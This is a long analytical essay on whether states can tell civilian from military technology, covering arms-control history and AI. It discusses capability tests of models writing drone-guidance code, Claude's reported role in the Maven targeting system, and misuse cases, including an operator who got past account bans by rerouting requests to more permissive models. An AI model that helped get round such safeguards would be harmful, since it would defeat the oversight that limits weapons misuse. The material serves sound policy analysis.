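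Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket became less alike, though neither the United States nor the Soviet Union redesigned its rockets to reassure the other. Armies moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, and later onto mobile launchers, to survive an attack. Missiles increasingly used solid fuel and had to be ready to fire at short notice in any weather. Space rockets became larger to lift heavier loads. They kept using liquid fuel and stood for days on well-known launch pads while their crews waited for good conditions. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries limited their long-range missiles in the SALT agreements of the 1970s.

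Vaynman co-wrote two different explanations of this success. With Coe, she credited better satellite surveillance, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspections. With Volpe, she credits the growing difference between the rockets, and they point out that the 1971 intelligence estimate based its conclusion on the rockets' designs and launch facilities, not on better cameras. Both factors seem to have been necessary. Analysts needed photographs to tell a silo from a launch pad, but satellites had already found the Soviet launch sites by 1962, and that had not been enough.

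The freeze faced other obstacles. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their appendix that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so it had little reason to fix the numbers where they were. American officials were privately unsure about their own proposal, partly because inspections might reveal secrets about their warheads. Vaynman and Volpe score the technology as low in integration, which should make such disclosure problems mild.

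The difference between the two kinds of rocket may not last. China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and Iran has tested a solid-fuelled rocket for launching them.

### How satellites became harder to tell apart

Space systems moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites could do very little, so their orbits and radio signals usually revealed their purpose. Many spy satellites had to pass over the poles so that new territory came into view as the Earth turned beneath them. In 1969, an American analyst concluded that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information.

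The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the lack of inspections to the ease of telling military satellites from scientific ones, which made American officials confident that their own intelligence would catch a violation. The appendix gives other reasons. Neither side had much to gain by cheating, because a missile could deliver a warhead more cheaply and effectively than a satellite. The United States also worried that if it asked to inspect Soviet launches, the Soviet Union would ask to inspect American spy satellites.

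During the 1970s, crewed spaceflight turned toward space stations, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock in more ways. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the American Space Shuttle would attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Their fear is the clearest sign in the study that uses that are hard to tell apart can alarm a rival as well as complicate a treaty. Meanwhile, armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, targeting and reconnaissance, and companies began to use them for shipping and surveying.

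The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 and failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it, and they suspected that the Soviet Union could hide weapons on its satellites. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed. In a 1984 document, the Reagan administration described both the detection and disclosure problems to Congress. It said that a full ban would be impossible to verify because some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites, and that inspections might expose sensitive information about American space systems and harm civilian uses of space.

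The best evidence that the technology mattered comes from June 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited their missiles, while making little progress in their talks on anti-satellite weapons. Poor relations cannot easily explain why the same two governments could agree on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was still six months away.

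Still, officials who call a ban unverifiable may have other reasons for not wanting it. The United States was working on its own anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses an earlier case to show how much politics goes into such judgements. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The uncertainty was real, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government's number was a political decision about how much uncertainty to accept. Officials who said in 1984 that verification was impossible were making the same kind of decision.

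### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Nuclear technology scores low on every attribute of distinguishability. A weapons programme can use the same plants as an energy programme and follow the same path until the last stage, when engineers turn the material into a weapon. By then, a country with a large stock of enriched uranium or plutonium is close to having one. In 1968, the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be the closest to a bomb.

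Despite this, most countries have accepted inspections of their nuclear plants under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute their acceptance to the technology's low integration. Nuclear plants are expensive, do few things and usually stand apart from other industries and military bases. An inspector who sees everything inside one learns how quickly the country could build a bomb, but very little about its tanks, aircraft or factories.

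Their example is West Germany, whose officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets. The officials did not mention any danger to the country's other forces. They also thought the inspections had an advantage, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The treaty leaves countries free to produce nuclear material as long as inspectors can check it. Governments have strengthened the system after failures. India used plutonium from a supposedly civilian reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, and suppliers responded by tightening export rules. After inspectors discovered in the early 1990s how much Iraq had hidden, a 1997 agreement gave them more power to look for secret sites.

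Iraq is also a problem for the theory. Its nuclear programme used the same kinds of technology as everyone else's, but inspections threatened the government's survival. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as proof that he was still hiding something.

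So the damage an inspection can do depends on what else is in the building and on who sends the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman allow for this, since they expect disclosure to harm a secretive state more than an open one. A score based on the technology alone cannot reflect these differences.

The bargain over nuclear technology was also unequal. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons but wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they pressured those countries to join the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe reply that these motives explain why the powerful wanted a treaty but not why others could accept the inspections. This is a fair point, but it means the nuclear case provides little evidence about whether two equal rivals would inspect each other.

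### Weak points in the study

Vaynman and Volpe made all the important judgements themselves: how to score each technology, how to describe the outcome and how well the two fit. Their codebook contains the right questions but no formula for combining the answers. But they published their case studies in full, so readers can check the scores, a few of which look doubtful.

Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian fixed-wing aircraft as easy to tell apart throughout 1903–2020, but the governments that tried to limit air forces between the world wars thought the opposite. Coe and Vaynman found that British officials worried about the narrow line between commercial and military aviation. The United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. No agreement followed. Those years would have supported Vaynman and Volpe's theory if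 they had treated them as a separate episode with low distinguishability. The example still shows that a single score for a long period can hide a lot of variation within it.

Chemical weapons are a second doubtful case for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe score them the same as modern biotechnology, with both hard to tell apart, little used by armed forces and widely used in civilian industry. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the detection zone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention has none, so each technology ended up in the zone that matches its outcome. Vaynman and Volpe justify putting chemical weapons in the detection zone by citing the weapons' limited military role, but by their own account biological weapons had a limited role too. If chemical weapons belonged in the dead zone, states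 would have reached agreements on two of its six technologies, one of them with the kind of inspections that the theory rules out there. The chemical industry insisted on protection for its trade secrets, and negotiators found a way to provide it.

Politics may explain some of the difference between these two treaties. Daley notes that talks on biological weapons inspections also broke down over export controls and biodefence research, though he agrees that the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

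Some of the predictions are also loose. Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest" prospects for arms control on technologies in the detection zone. They count both the failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear treaty as strong support, and it is hard to think of a result they would have counted against the theory. They also count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles, a dead zone technology, as strong support. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles have no agreements either, but they rate the support from those cases as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive. It is not obvious why states would have found limits on motor vehicles any more attractive.

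Vaynman and Volpe set aside other causes, such as the balance of power and domestic politics, and ask what technology does if everything else is equal, which it rarely has been in history. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to be open to an agreement before it matters whether they can verify it. Vaynman has since turned to domestic politics in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*. According to New Books Network, she argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

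The count of 23 strong cases does not prove much, because there are only 29 episodes and many competing causes. The comparisons over time are more persuasive. Rockets and satellites changed in opposite directions during the same decade, and so did the talks about them between the same two rivals.

### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look just like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings to tell them apart. But armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that even a small disclosure could reveal secrets about other weapons or products, so states would refuse access. They think this would block agreements on military AI even after states understood its uses well and had reached rough parity. They suggest that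 states might do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities.

The argument is reasonable, but Vaynman and Volpe's data cannot test it. Their study covers only weapons and weapon platforms, not components, means of production, or technologies that improve other weapons, and AI mostly belongs in that last group. They explain in their appendix that they would score semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. States have never agreed to limit either technology, so including such cases would have made the results look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe left these cases out because states had little to gain from mutual limits, and the lack of agreements might therefore have nothing to do with inspections.

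The same caution applies to AI. If states never agree to limit it, one reason may be that they do not want to. The history of semiconductors will be a poor guide if AI becomes dangerous enough to change their minds.

One episode in the appendix comes close to a test. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into Germany to stop its factories from making arms. The effort covered about 7,000 factories, and Germany had no power to keep the inspectors out, so disclosure was not an obstacle. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war, but they struggled because many machines could do both. One firm produced artillery under cover of making railway equipment, and inspectors had to keep coming back unannounced. This supports the half of the forecast about detection, since general-purpose tools were hard to classify even at close range. Still,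 Coe and Vaynman found that both British and French officials thought the inspections had worked.

The claim that the two problems together will "doom" agreements on AI has less support. It rests on the five episodes in the dead zone, and states reached a weak agreement in one of them. The article examines only one of the five, the anti-satellite talks, in any depth. The history of rockets also shows that a technology can leave a difficult zone within about ten years, for reasons unrelated to arms control.

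The forecast also treats AI as a single technology. Daley concludes that the large clusters of chips that companies use to train the most advanced models sit "uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters occupy big industrial sites that use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, so they are easier to find than a biological laboratory. But the same chips can serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next, and the building would look the same in a satellite photograph.

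## Telling civilian from military AI, from chips to deployment

Besides the data centre, an outside state can look at the model it produces, the software and machines built around that model, and the customers who use it. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) scores these stages separately for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. He starts from Vaynman and Volpe's framework but thinks distinguishability varies too much over a model's development for one score to be useful. The scores are his own judgement, and he works for OpenAI, which sells such models.

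| Stage | Component | How easily outsiders can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compute (the processing power used to train or run models) | Low to medium |
| | Data | Low |
| | Algorithms | Very low |
| Capabilities | The model's generality, its specialist knowledge, and doubt about what it can do | Falls as any of these grows |
| Use cases | Hardware | High |
| | Software | Medium |
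| | The information observers have to work with | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialised civilian and military versions | Rises with specialisation |
| | Spillover of civilian advances into military ones | Falls with spillover |

Hickey's only high score goes to hardware, which comes late in the process. Inputs score worst, though he also considers them the least threatening.

### Chips, data and algorithms

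Compute is the easiest input to find. Besides the size and power use that Daley mentioned, a site that trains a leading model gives off heat that sensors can detect. Outside states can also track the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made them when Hickey wrote, and it had few customers. Hickey thinks power, water and heat might even reveal whether a site is training a new model or running a finished one.

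But states build such sites for both civilian and military purposes, so counting them leaves a neighbour's 20% suspicion unchanged. Regulating compute restrains both kinds of user for the same reason, which is why Hickey calls it "a coarse tool".

The type of chip is a slightly better clue. Armed forces in the field care more about durability and security than speed, so Hickey expected weapons to carry older, tougher chips than commercial data centres use. He made an exception for weapons research and intelligence processing, which could run on ordinary commercial chips. That exception now looks large, because the best-documented military use of a commercial model, in the American targeting system Maven, is mostly intelligence processing.

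Early in development, training data is weak evidence of a model's purpose. Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text and images, and a military laboratory could use much the same collection as a commercial one. Some then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set. A set of satellite images of missile launchers would give an inspector good evidence of a military purpose. But outsiders cannot see the set, and the developer can leave fine-tuning until everything else is finished. Civilian and military nuclear programmes also separate only near the end, but they are easier to tell apart because inspectors can weigh the uranium.

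Algorithms score lowest. Companies guard the details of their methods, and a finished model is a set of numbers, called weights, that fits in relatively small files. A company or a thief could copy those files from a commercial data centre to a military network, and satellite photographs would show no change.

### What a model can do

If a company sells access to its model, a foreign government can test it like any other customer. The tests show what the model can do, but that is a poor guide to how anyone is using it. Hickey points out that a military campaign takes strategic awareness and long-term planning, and that businesses want both. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help sort the wounded on a battlefield.

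Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, measured how far this overlap goes in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The paper covers general-purpose models, namely several versions of Claude and some Chinese models, including Kimi K3. In one test, the models had to identify where a photograph was taken without searching the web. In another, they wrote software to steer a small simulated drone into a vehicle using only the drone's camera and simple instruments.

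| Model | Median error in locating a photograph | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 53% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% |

For comparison, the best human players of a similar photograph game have a median error of 151 km, and they can look around the scene. The drone results are less impressive because none of the models could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong on a battlefield.

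The two tests also rank the models differently. The Mythos models were far better at working out where photographs were taken, but Opus 5 hit more cars, so an outsider could not have predicted one result from the other. Hickey calls this capability uncertainty. A rival can estimate a missile's range, but even the company that builds a model has to test it to learn what it can do, and armed forces usually test in secret.

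### Conversion by fine-tuning, prompt or contract

A general model scores worst on conversion speed, the last of Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes. Fine-tuning a model is quick compared with building one, because it needs far less data. In Hickey's example, a model that recognises objects in general can be fine-tuned to spot the movements of an enemy's missiles.

Switching a model from civilian to military use with a prompt is even quicker. Nobody retrained the models for Anthropic's drone test. Each received a written brief, a place to write and run code, and feedback from 12 simulated flights. The same weights could be used for a shop's accounts, so for a task like this, the switch takes only as long as writing the brief.

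A contract can move a model from civilian to military use without changing the model. Adapting it to that use is slower. Hickey lists the costs of fitting a model to military hardware, making it work with existing defence systems and testing it under military conditions, and staff also have to learn new ways of working. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Claude became part of the Maven system in late 2024, more than a year before the war began. A rival that learned of such an arrangement early would have some warning, but it would get none from watching only the model.

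### Systems built for one job

Much military AI is narrower than this, and its purpose is easier to recognise. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system whose software handles short- and medium-range missiles and little else. He writes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it near the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles, and that this limitation let the United States show that it was worried about Iran. But Russia later complained that the launchers at Aegis sites in Romania and Poland could also fire cruise missiles.

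Hickey worries that general models will weaken such signals, because a model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict the path of a long-range one. He concedes that Aegis still could not attack distant targets without hardware changes, since its radar and interceptors limit what it can do regardless of the model it runs.

Guidance software has no such hardware to reveal its purpose, but anyone who read the code from Anthropic's drone test would see what it was for, because it directs a drone to lock onto a vehicle and fly into it. The purpose of code for some related tasks is more ambiguous. Anthropic also had models write code to drop a payload over a target, and a company that delivers parcels by drone would want something similar.

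How well an outside state can judge each of these systems depends on whether it can see the system and, if it can, whether the system's purpose is obvious.

| | Can an outside state see it? | Is the purpose plain once seen? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Yes | No |
| General model | If the developer releases it or sells access | No |
| Software that steers a drone into a vehicle | Rarely | Yes |
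| Screen that ranks targets and matches them with weapons | Only if the owner shows it | Yes |
| Missile-defence battery | Yes | Mostly |

The term "AI" covers every row, so a single score for AI means very little. Vaynman and Volpe forecast that the signs of purpose will lie hidden in the code. This describes the third and fourth rows fairly well, but it is too optimistic about the second, where an inspector could study the model for a month and find no sign of its purpose.

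### Software flaws, for repair or attack

A model that finds flaws in software is hard to classify as civilian or military at the use-case stage. The program's maker can use the model's report to fix a flaw, and an attacker can use it to break in. Both need the same model, code and prompt. The two uses differ only once someone reports the flaw to the maker. Even a fix can help attackers, who study newly published ones to find the flaw and exploit it before everyone has updated.

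A government can adopt an AI model while also having to defend against it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the Trump administration was moving to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model across the federal government while agency heads were trying to work out how to protect their systems from attacks that used it.

The same ambiguity shows up in individual accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The payments, $2,000 and $5,000, came from two companies the same person had broken into and extorted. An employee who saw only the bounty reports would have taken their author for a helpful researcher.

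In a case from the same month, September 2026, an Iran-linked account used Claude to catalogue publicly known flaws in ships' satellite terminals, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). A shipping company's security staff might compile the same catalogue before updating their equipment. The account's other work was harder to explain as civilian, since it included "targeting handbooks" and a program for tracking American naval positions. Anthropic said it was unclear whether any Iranian operation had used the results.

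Anthropic could at least read what that user wrote. If an American agency ran Mythos, a foreign government would see, at most, that the agency had the model. It could take a large number of published repairs as a good sign, but the agency could publish repairs for some flaws and keep others secret on the same day, and the foreign government could not count the secret ones.

Even a company that can read its users' requests often cannot tell what the requests are for. Anthropic says it has this problem in biology, where the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. In May 2026, its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, could become more transmissible. The researchers appeared from the text to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another case, an account was buying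 goods for Russian government and defence customers. Its requests for quotes looked ordinary individually, but the account also contained briefings on how to evade European trade controls.

These signs came from context, such as an institution's name or the rest of an account's history. Asking the users might not help either, because they may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of scientists employed to develop biological weapons thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

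### Claude and the Maven targeting system

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials said openly that they relied on Maven, a system made by the data company Palantir, to identify targets and help choose weapons. Maven began in 2017 as a narrow tool that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. By 2026, according to Klare, it combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications in one picture of the battlefield, and could suggest which unit should strike a target and how. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign.

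Claude's part is less certain. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story, cites unnamed people familiar with the system who said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that most parts of the military used the two together every day. The Decoder, drawing on the Post and the Guardian, adds that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them by importance and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. Most of these accounts attribute the work to the combined system, so they don't show which tasks Claude performed. In early March, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

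The worst-documented and most disputed part is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day. Klare puts the dead at more than 170, mostly students, while *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) gives an estimate of 120 children. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a base, and that the site was put on an AI-generated target list without enough human checking. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Klare concludes that AI's role in the strike is unclear.

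Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in it. He also said that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. Since he could not say what had happened in this case, he can only have been judging this kind of use in general. According to Axios, Anthropic had told a court in April that it had no visibility into Claude, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon had deployed it. Newsday (2026) reported the related claim that Anthropic could not manipulate the model on classified military networks. Anthropic made these statements in a lawsuit over whether it was a security risk, so it had a reason to stress how little control it had. But its lack of knowledge is plausible, because classified networks are designed to keep outsiders from seeing in.

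So the maker of the model could not tell a questioner what the model had done, and a rival state would have had even less information. Claude's connection with Maven was revealed by public contracts, officials' speeches, leaks and court papers, and nothing about the public version of Claude would have revealed it. The $200 million contract that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025 showed that the military was a customer, but not what it was buying. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reported that Iran had accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude. By then, newspapers had been discussing the link for eight months. A country whose press reported less, and whose army and software companies did not fight public lawsuits, would leave far fewer traces.

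Maven also shows how easily suspicion could spread from one company to the rest. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on Claude's use, the military turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI, though officials kept using Claude while they prepared a replacement. If one general model can replace another in a targeting system, a rival has to treat every company with a comparable model as a possible military supplier.

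### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A user can remove the safety training and fine-tune the model on private data, and the developer has no records of use to check after the download. When Claude runs on a classified network, outsiders at least know who the customer is, but an open-weight model may have users nobody else knows about.

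The best-known military example became public only because its developers wrote about it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no way to detect it. The research paper doesn't prove that any military unit used the tool, but it shows that a model's country of origin doesn't reliably indicate which armed forces will build on it.

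Open-weight models are no longer much weaker than closed ones. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K3 matched the leading models at linking one person's accounts across social networks, except in the hardest cases, but it lagged well behind the best on the drone tasks. These tests measure what the model can do and don't show that any army has used it.

Open weights make a rival's technology easier to judge in one respect. Any government can download Kimi K3 and test it for as long as it likes, as Anthropic did, which leaves less doubt about what the model can do. The government also gets the same model for its own use, which should make the release less frightening. The remaining doubt is about fine-tuned versions that were never published.

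Blocking users of a hosted model does not remove this doubt, because they can go elsewhere. The chikungunya request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of researchers, with links to civilian and military institutions. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator returned within days and reprogrammed the service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, whose providers may or may not monitor such requests.

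### Are more capable models harder to tell apart?

Hickey expects the line between civilian and military AI to fade as models improve, because a more general model can do more civilian and military tasks and is easier to switch between them. In 2024, he thought that armed forces had barely begun to use foundation models and that the models were too unreliable for many military tasks. Developments since then allow a rough test of his prediction.

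Some of the evidence supports Hickey. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' large lead in working out where photographs were taken to better vision and knowledge of the world, which any customer would want, so a developer can produce a military skill without aiming for one. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, also see the boundary between narrow and general capabilities blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. They work for OpenAI, as Hickey does, so this is not an independent check on his view.

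More capable models may also remove signs that intelligence agencies used to rely on. A country once had to hire guidance engineers to build guided weapons and rooms full of analysts to track thousands of people, and rivals could notice the hiring. In Anthropic's account-linking test, a typical case came to about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes. If a general model does most of this work, rivals would have fewer specialists to notice.

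Other evidence fits the claim less well. Claude entered Maven in late 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now, and its presence there was no easier to detect from outside. Distinguishability seems to fall steeply once a model is good enough to be useful to an army, and is then so low that it can't fall much further. The hardware around the model has changed less. An attack drone still looks like an attack drone when a better model writes its software, though many military drones were already hard to tell from civilian ones.

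Better models can also help the observer. Hickey expects them to sift satellite images and other sensor data that analysts have no time to examine, but he adds that they also make convincing fakes easier to produce, and he leaves open which effect will be larger. One account that Anthropic banned in 2026 is an example of a general model helping an observer. Its user, who claimed to edit a Chinese defence publication, wanted to know who supplied a device for an American microwave weapon. The suppliers had deliberately obscured their ownership, and the user had Claude piece it together from public records. Anthropic does not say whether Claude's answer was right.

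Hickey's claim needs the most care where he uses spillover to measure distinguishability. He divides the percentage gain in military capability by the percentage gain in civilian capability that led to it. If a 20% improvement in civilian models raises military capability by 2%, the ratio is 0.1, and if it raises military capability by 20%, the ratio is 1. Hickey takes a ratio near 1 to mean low distinguishability. But the ratio measures how much a civilian advance matters to a rival's safety, which could change without affecting whether the rival can tell what anyone is using the advance for, and vice versa.

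More dangerous military AI can worsen the security dilemma even when the signs are no harder to read. In the earlier railway example, blurred signs left the neighbour's suspicion at 23% or 17%, below the 30% threshold at which it would arm. Now suppose that better models make a military programme twice as dangerous, so that the loss from being unprepared rises from 100 units to 200. The threshold falls to 15%, and the neighbour always arms.

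## James Johnson's account of the AI-security dilemma

A state may fear a rival's AI even if it knows what the AI is for. Meserole's 2018 account of AI and the security dilemma is based on two other uncertainties, namely how powerful the technology will become and how armed forces will use it. He points out that in the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how an army would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. The possibility that a rival will find an equally surprising use for AI is enough to worry military planners.

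Meserole saw one advantage in commercial development, which is that markets give everyone some information about what AI can do. This shaped his advice to the United States and China. Full cooperation, with open trade and joint monitoring of military uses, would make each country depend on a rival it distrusted. Full competition, with strict export controls on both sides, would be very expensive and cut off the information that markets provide. He settled on a mixture as the "least worst option", in which the two countries would restrict some of the hardware needed to produce AI, trade its applications fairly freely, and share information about whatever they restricted.

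James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, extended the problem to nuclear strategy. His book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) examines whether AI will make states more or less likely to use nuclear weapons. Its fourth chapter, "AI-security dilemma: Insecurity, mistrust, and misperception under the nuclear shadow", treats uncertainty about whether AI is meant for civilian or military use as one of several sources of fear. Nuclear rivals especially fear losing their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that expects to lose this ability soon has a reason to use its nuclear weapons first.

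### Aggravators and regulators

Johnson calls the conditions that worsen a security dilemma "aggravators" and those that ease it "regulators". Aggravators have an effect only where there is some distrust between states, so British leaders do not arm against American AI.

He also divides conditions into structural and non-structural. Scholars usually call a condition structural if any government in the same position would face it, such as anarchy or the weapons that exist at the time. Non-structural conditions depend on who governs and how they think. A review on the website Stratheia lists the chapter's subjects as dual-use technology, psychology, the offence-defence balance, the US–China relationship, and the leaders and types of regime involved. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis that draws on Johnson's work, notes that he counts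 low distinguishability among the conditions that aggravate the dilemma.

Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, suggests that AI could also ease the security dilemma by giving commanders a better picture of events and more time to decide. It could help uncrewed submarines and aircraft survive an attack, so the states that own them would worry less about losing the ability to retaliate. But a system that gives one state a better picture may do so by finding another state's missile launchers, which is unlikely to reassure that other state.

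Johnson nevertheless calls AI "a dilemma aggravator primus inter pares", or first among equals. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), another review of the book, gives three reasons. Breakthroughs may come so fast that states would rather move first than risk being second. States may mistake peaceful commercial capabilities for threats. And the firms that develop the technology are largely outside government control.

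### Commercial technology in private hands

The mass of data from civilian communication and navigation satellites is one commercial capability that could alarm a rival, according to Arms Control Today, because an attacker could use it. Unlike the threat from a secret bomb programme, this threat does not depend on deception, since a company with no military aims may still own something that frightens a foreign army.

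Private ownership adds a problem that would remain even if states could tell civilian AI from military AI, because a government can promise restraint for its army but not for a company it does not control. The reviewer mentions Elon Musk, who changed the operation of his Starlink satellites, apparently in response to a nuclear threat from Vladimir Putin. The episode shows that one businessman's decision can matter in a war, but it does not show that the decision led any state to arm. Kot sees more danger in firms that answer too closely to the state.

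Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020) describes a dispute over ambiguous equipment. In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to shipping. The United States said the drone was a "sovereign immune vessel" and that taking it was unlawful. China returned it after days of argument. Neither side fired, and diplomats had time to talk. Johnson worries about similar disputes in which machines act within minutes.

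Having to decide quickly can cancel the benefit of high distinguishability. In the railway example, when signs were clear and arming was cheap, the neighbour armed against only one peaceful builder in ten. If it has to decide before it can look for signs, it has only its initial 20% suspicion to go on, and it arms every time. If arming is expensive, the hurried neighbour never arms, so haste does not always make things worse. Time pressure matters mainly in crises, since a state deciding whether to build up its forces over five years has plenty of time to look for signs.

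### Attack, defence and the ability to retaliate

AI also makes it harder to tell defence from attack, and nuclear weapons make this harder still. A state with a good missile defence could strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles and intercept the few fired in return. So a missile defence can threaten a rival, even though it only protects and should therefore be one of the weapons Jervis considers reassuring. Johnson expects AI to let missile defences improve their own performance, which current systems cannot do without human help. He adds that when a state uses dual-use technology such as AI to protect its nuclear forces, a rival could easily see a threat to its own ability to retaliate.

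It is unclear whether AI favours attack overall. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists defensive uses, such as detecting threats, alongside automated cyberattacks and influence campaigns. Nuclear strategists worry most about AI being used to find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that AI will make this easy. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at once, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. At sea, it would need a huge number of sensors. Its underwater drones would have to stay quiet for long periods on limited power and would struggle to communicate.

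Horowitz concedes that the danger grows if AI advances faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which researchers expected AI to do mathematical research in about 45 years on average, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. AI was doing it by 2026, earlier than even the low end of that range. That weakens his reassurance about software, but batteries and underwater communication have improved far more slowly.

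### Misreading by people and machines

The psychological part of Johnson's account has the most evidence behind it. Johnson writes that during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to warn its leaders of an American nuclear attack. The data that went into it was often biased, in effect reflecting Soviet officials' own suspicions. The officials treated its output as intelligence, and it made the Kremlin more afraid that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike.

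People also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. By contrast, when a Soviet early-warning system showed an American attack in 1983, the officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction.

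Johnson thinks China may be vulnerable to this kind of error because its leaders fear that their early-warning system would miss a real American attack. They have therefore prioritized avoiding missed attacks, but for a given quality of sensor, a system that misses fewer attacks gives more false alarms.

But people also misread each other without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, Johnson recalls that in 2016 a website falsely reported an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. AI makes such stories easier to produce.

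### Leaders and types of regime

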